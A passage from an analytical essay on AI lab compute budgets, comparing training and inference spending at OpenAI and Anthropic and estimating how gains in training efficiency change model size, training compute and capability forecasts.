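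By 2025, inference had caught up at OpenAI and took about half of all compute. Anthropic's split looks more like OpenAI's in 2024. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving tokens to customers in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). The remaining $6.5 billion or so of its compute and infrastructure expense probably went mostly to research and training.

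The table gives the training share both for final runs only and for all research and training. The narrower figures in the second and third rows assume that final runs still took a tenth of research and training, which neither company has confirmed.

| Lab and period | Training share, final runs only | Training share, all research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | 21% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 9% | about 50% |
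| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about 21% | about 73% |

Doubling training efficiency would make the best model about 2% larger with the lowest share in the table and about 22% larger with the highest. Both increases are well below the 43% that the Chinchilla law gives when inference compute is ignored.

The right training share depends on why labs run experiments. Experiments belong in it if a training run twice as large needs twice as many operations in preparatory experiments, but not if a lab would run the same experiments whatever model size it chose. The truth is probably in between. OpenAI's difficulty in applying new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 supports the first view, but researchers also test many ideas on small models.

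The figures are uncertain. OpenAI's came from documents it showed to investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last quarter. They also probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products, and including that spending would lower the training share. Anthropic's remaining $6.5 billion may include compute for non-paying users.

Whichever count is right, much of the benefit of cheaper training may come through research. In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and training as on its final runs. If half of that other spending went to training runs, doubling training efficiency would free more than $1 billion of it for experiments, compared with about $250 million from the final runs. More experiments could lead to better methods for the next model, which the fixed-budget calculation doesn't include.

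### Do labs spend the gain on better models?

Amodei's claim that labs put all their savings back into smarter models is easier to believe given how labs now buy compute. Anthropic has signed seven contracts worth a total of $630 billion, 70% of which is non-cancellable, according to Tully. Its compute commitments rose to $895 billion in a later filing, Rijo reports. Anthropic has to pay for the non-cancellable capacity whether or not it uses it, so if training takes fewer chips than expected, it has a strong reason to find another use for the rest.

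A lab could use the chips freed by more efficient training to serve customers instead of training larger models. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, nearly $7 for every dollar it spent serving tokens to customers. If it had more customers than it could serve, moving chips from training to inference would have been very profitable in the short run, although the $7 is an average and the next dollar spent on inference might have earned much less. Still, a lab under pressure to show a profit could well make that choice.

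Labs seem to reinvest the savings from more efficient training in different ways rather than simply keeping the money. Meta used eight times the compute to train a better 70-billion-parameter model. OpenAI made GPT-5 with a smaller final training run while its research spending rose, and GPT-6 Astra was reportedly OpenAI's largest run so far.

The fourth premise is therefore mostly true if it means more capable models, but weak if it means models with more parameters. Nesov was right that labs were giving up some capability for cheaper inference, but they still get better models when training becomes more efficient. For capability, all four premises hold well enough to make training efficiency one of the bottlenecks. Its effect is smaller than you would expect from the Chinchilla law alone, because labs also have to pay for inference.

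### Consequences for forecasts

Forecasts of parameter counts should give training efficiency little weight. Suppose training efficiency triples in a year, which is close to Epoch AI's working figure for algorithms, and a lab spends half of a fixed budget on training. The best model would have about 19% more parameters and train on the equivalent of twice as many tokens. The compute-optimal rule, which ignores inference, would predict 76% more parameters. The cost of inference, the number of users and the memory on each chip predict model size better than training efficiency does.

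Parameter count is also a poor measure of progress, because a lab could use the whole threefold gain to improve a model without changing its size.

Training compute is a better guide to capability, but how it changes depends on where the efficiency gain comes from. If the lab that spends half its budget on training doubles its training efficiency through cheaper chips, its training compute rises by 76%. If the gain comes from algorithms, its training compute falls by 12%, because the lab moves a little of its budget to inference. Loss improves by the same amount in both cases. A forecast based only on the number of operations would correctly predict an improvement in the first case but wrongly predict a decline in the second.

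Forecasters can partly correct for this by multiplying the operations in a run by an estimate of algorithmic efficiency. They should also count the operations used in post-training, which a calculation from parameters and pretraining tokens leaves out. The result will still be uncertain because estimates of algorithmic progress range from about twofold to sixfold a year.

Efficiency may matter more to these forecasts later in the decade. Anthropic and OpenAI together used roughly 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute could grow faster than the world's supply if they took a larger share. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only about as fast as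 the world's supply, and more of any further improvement would have to come from better training methods.
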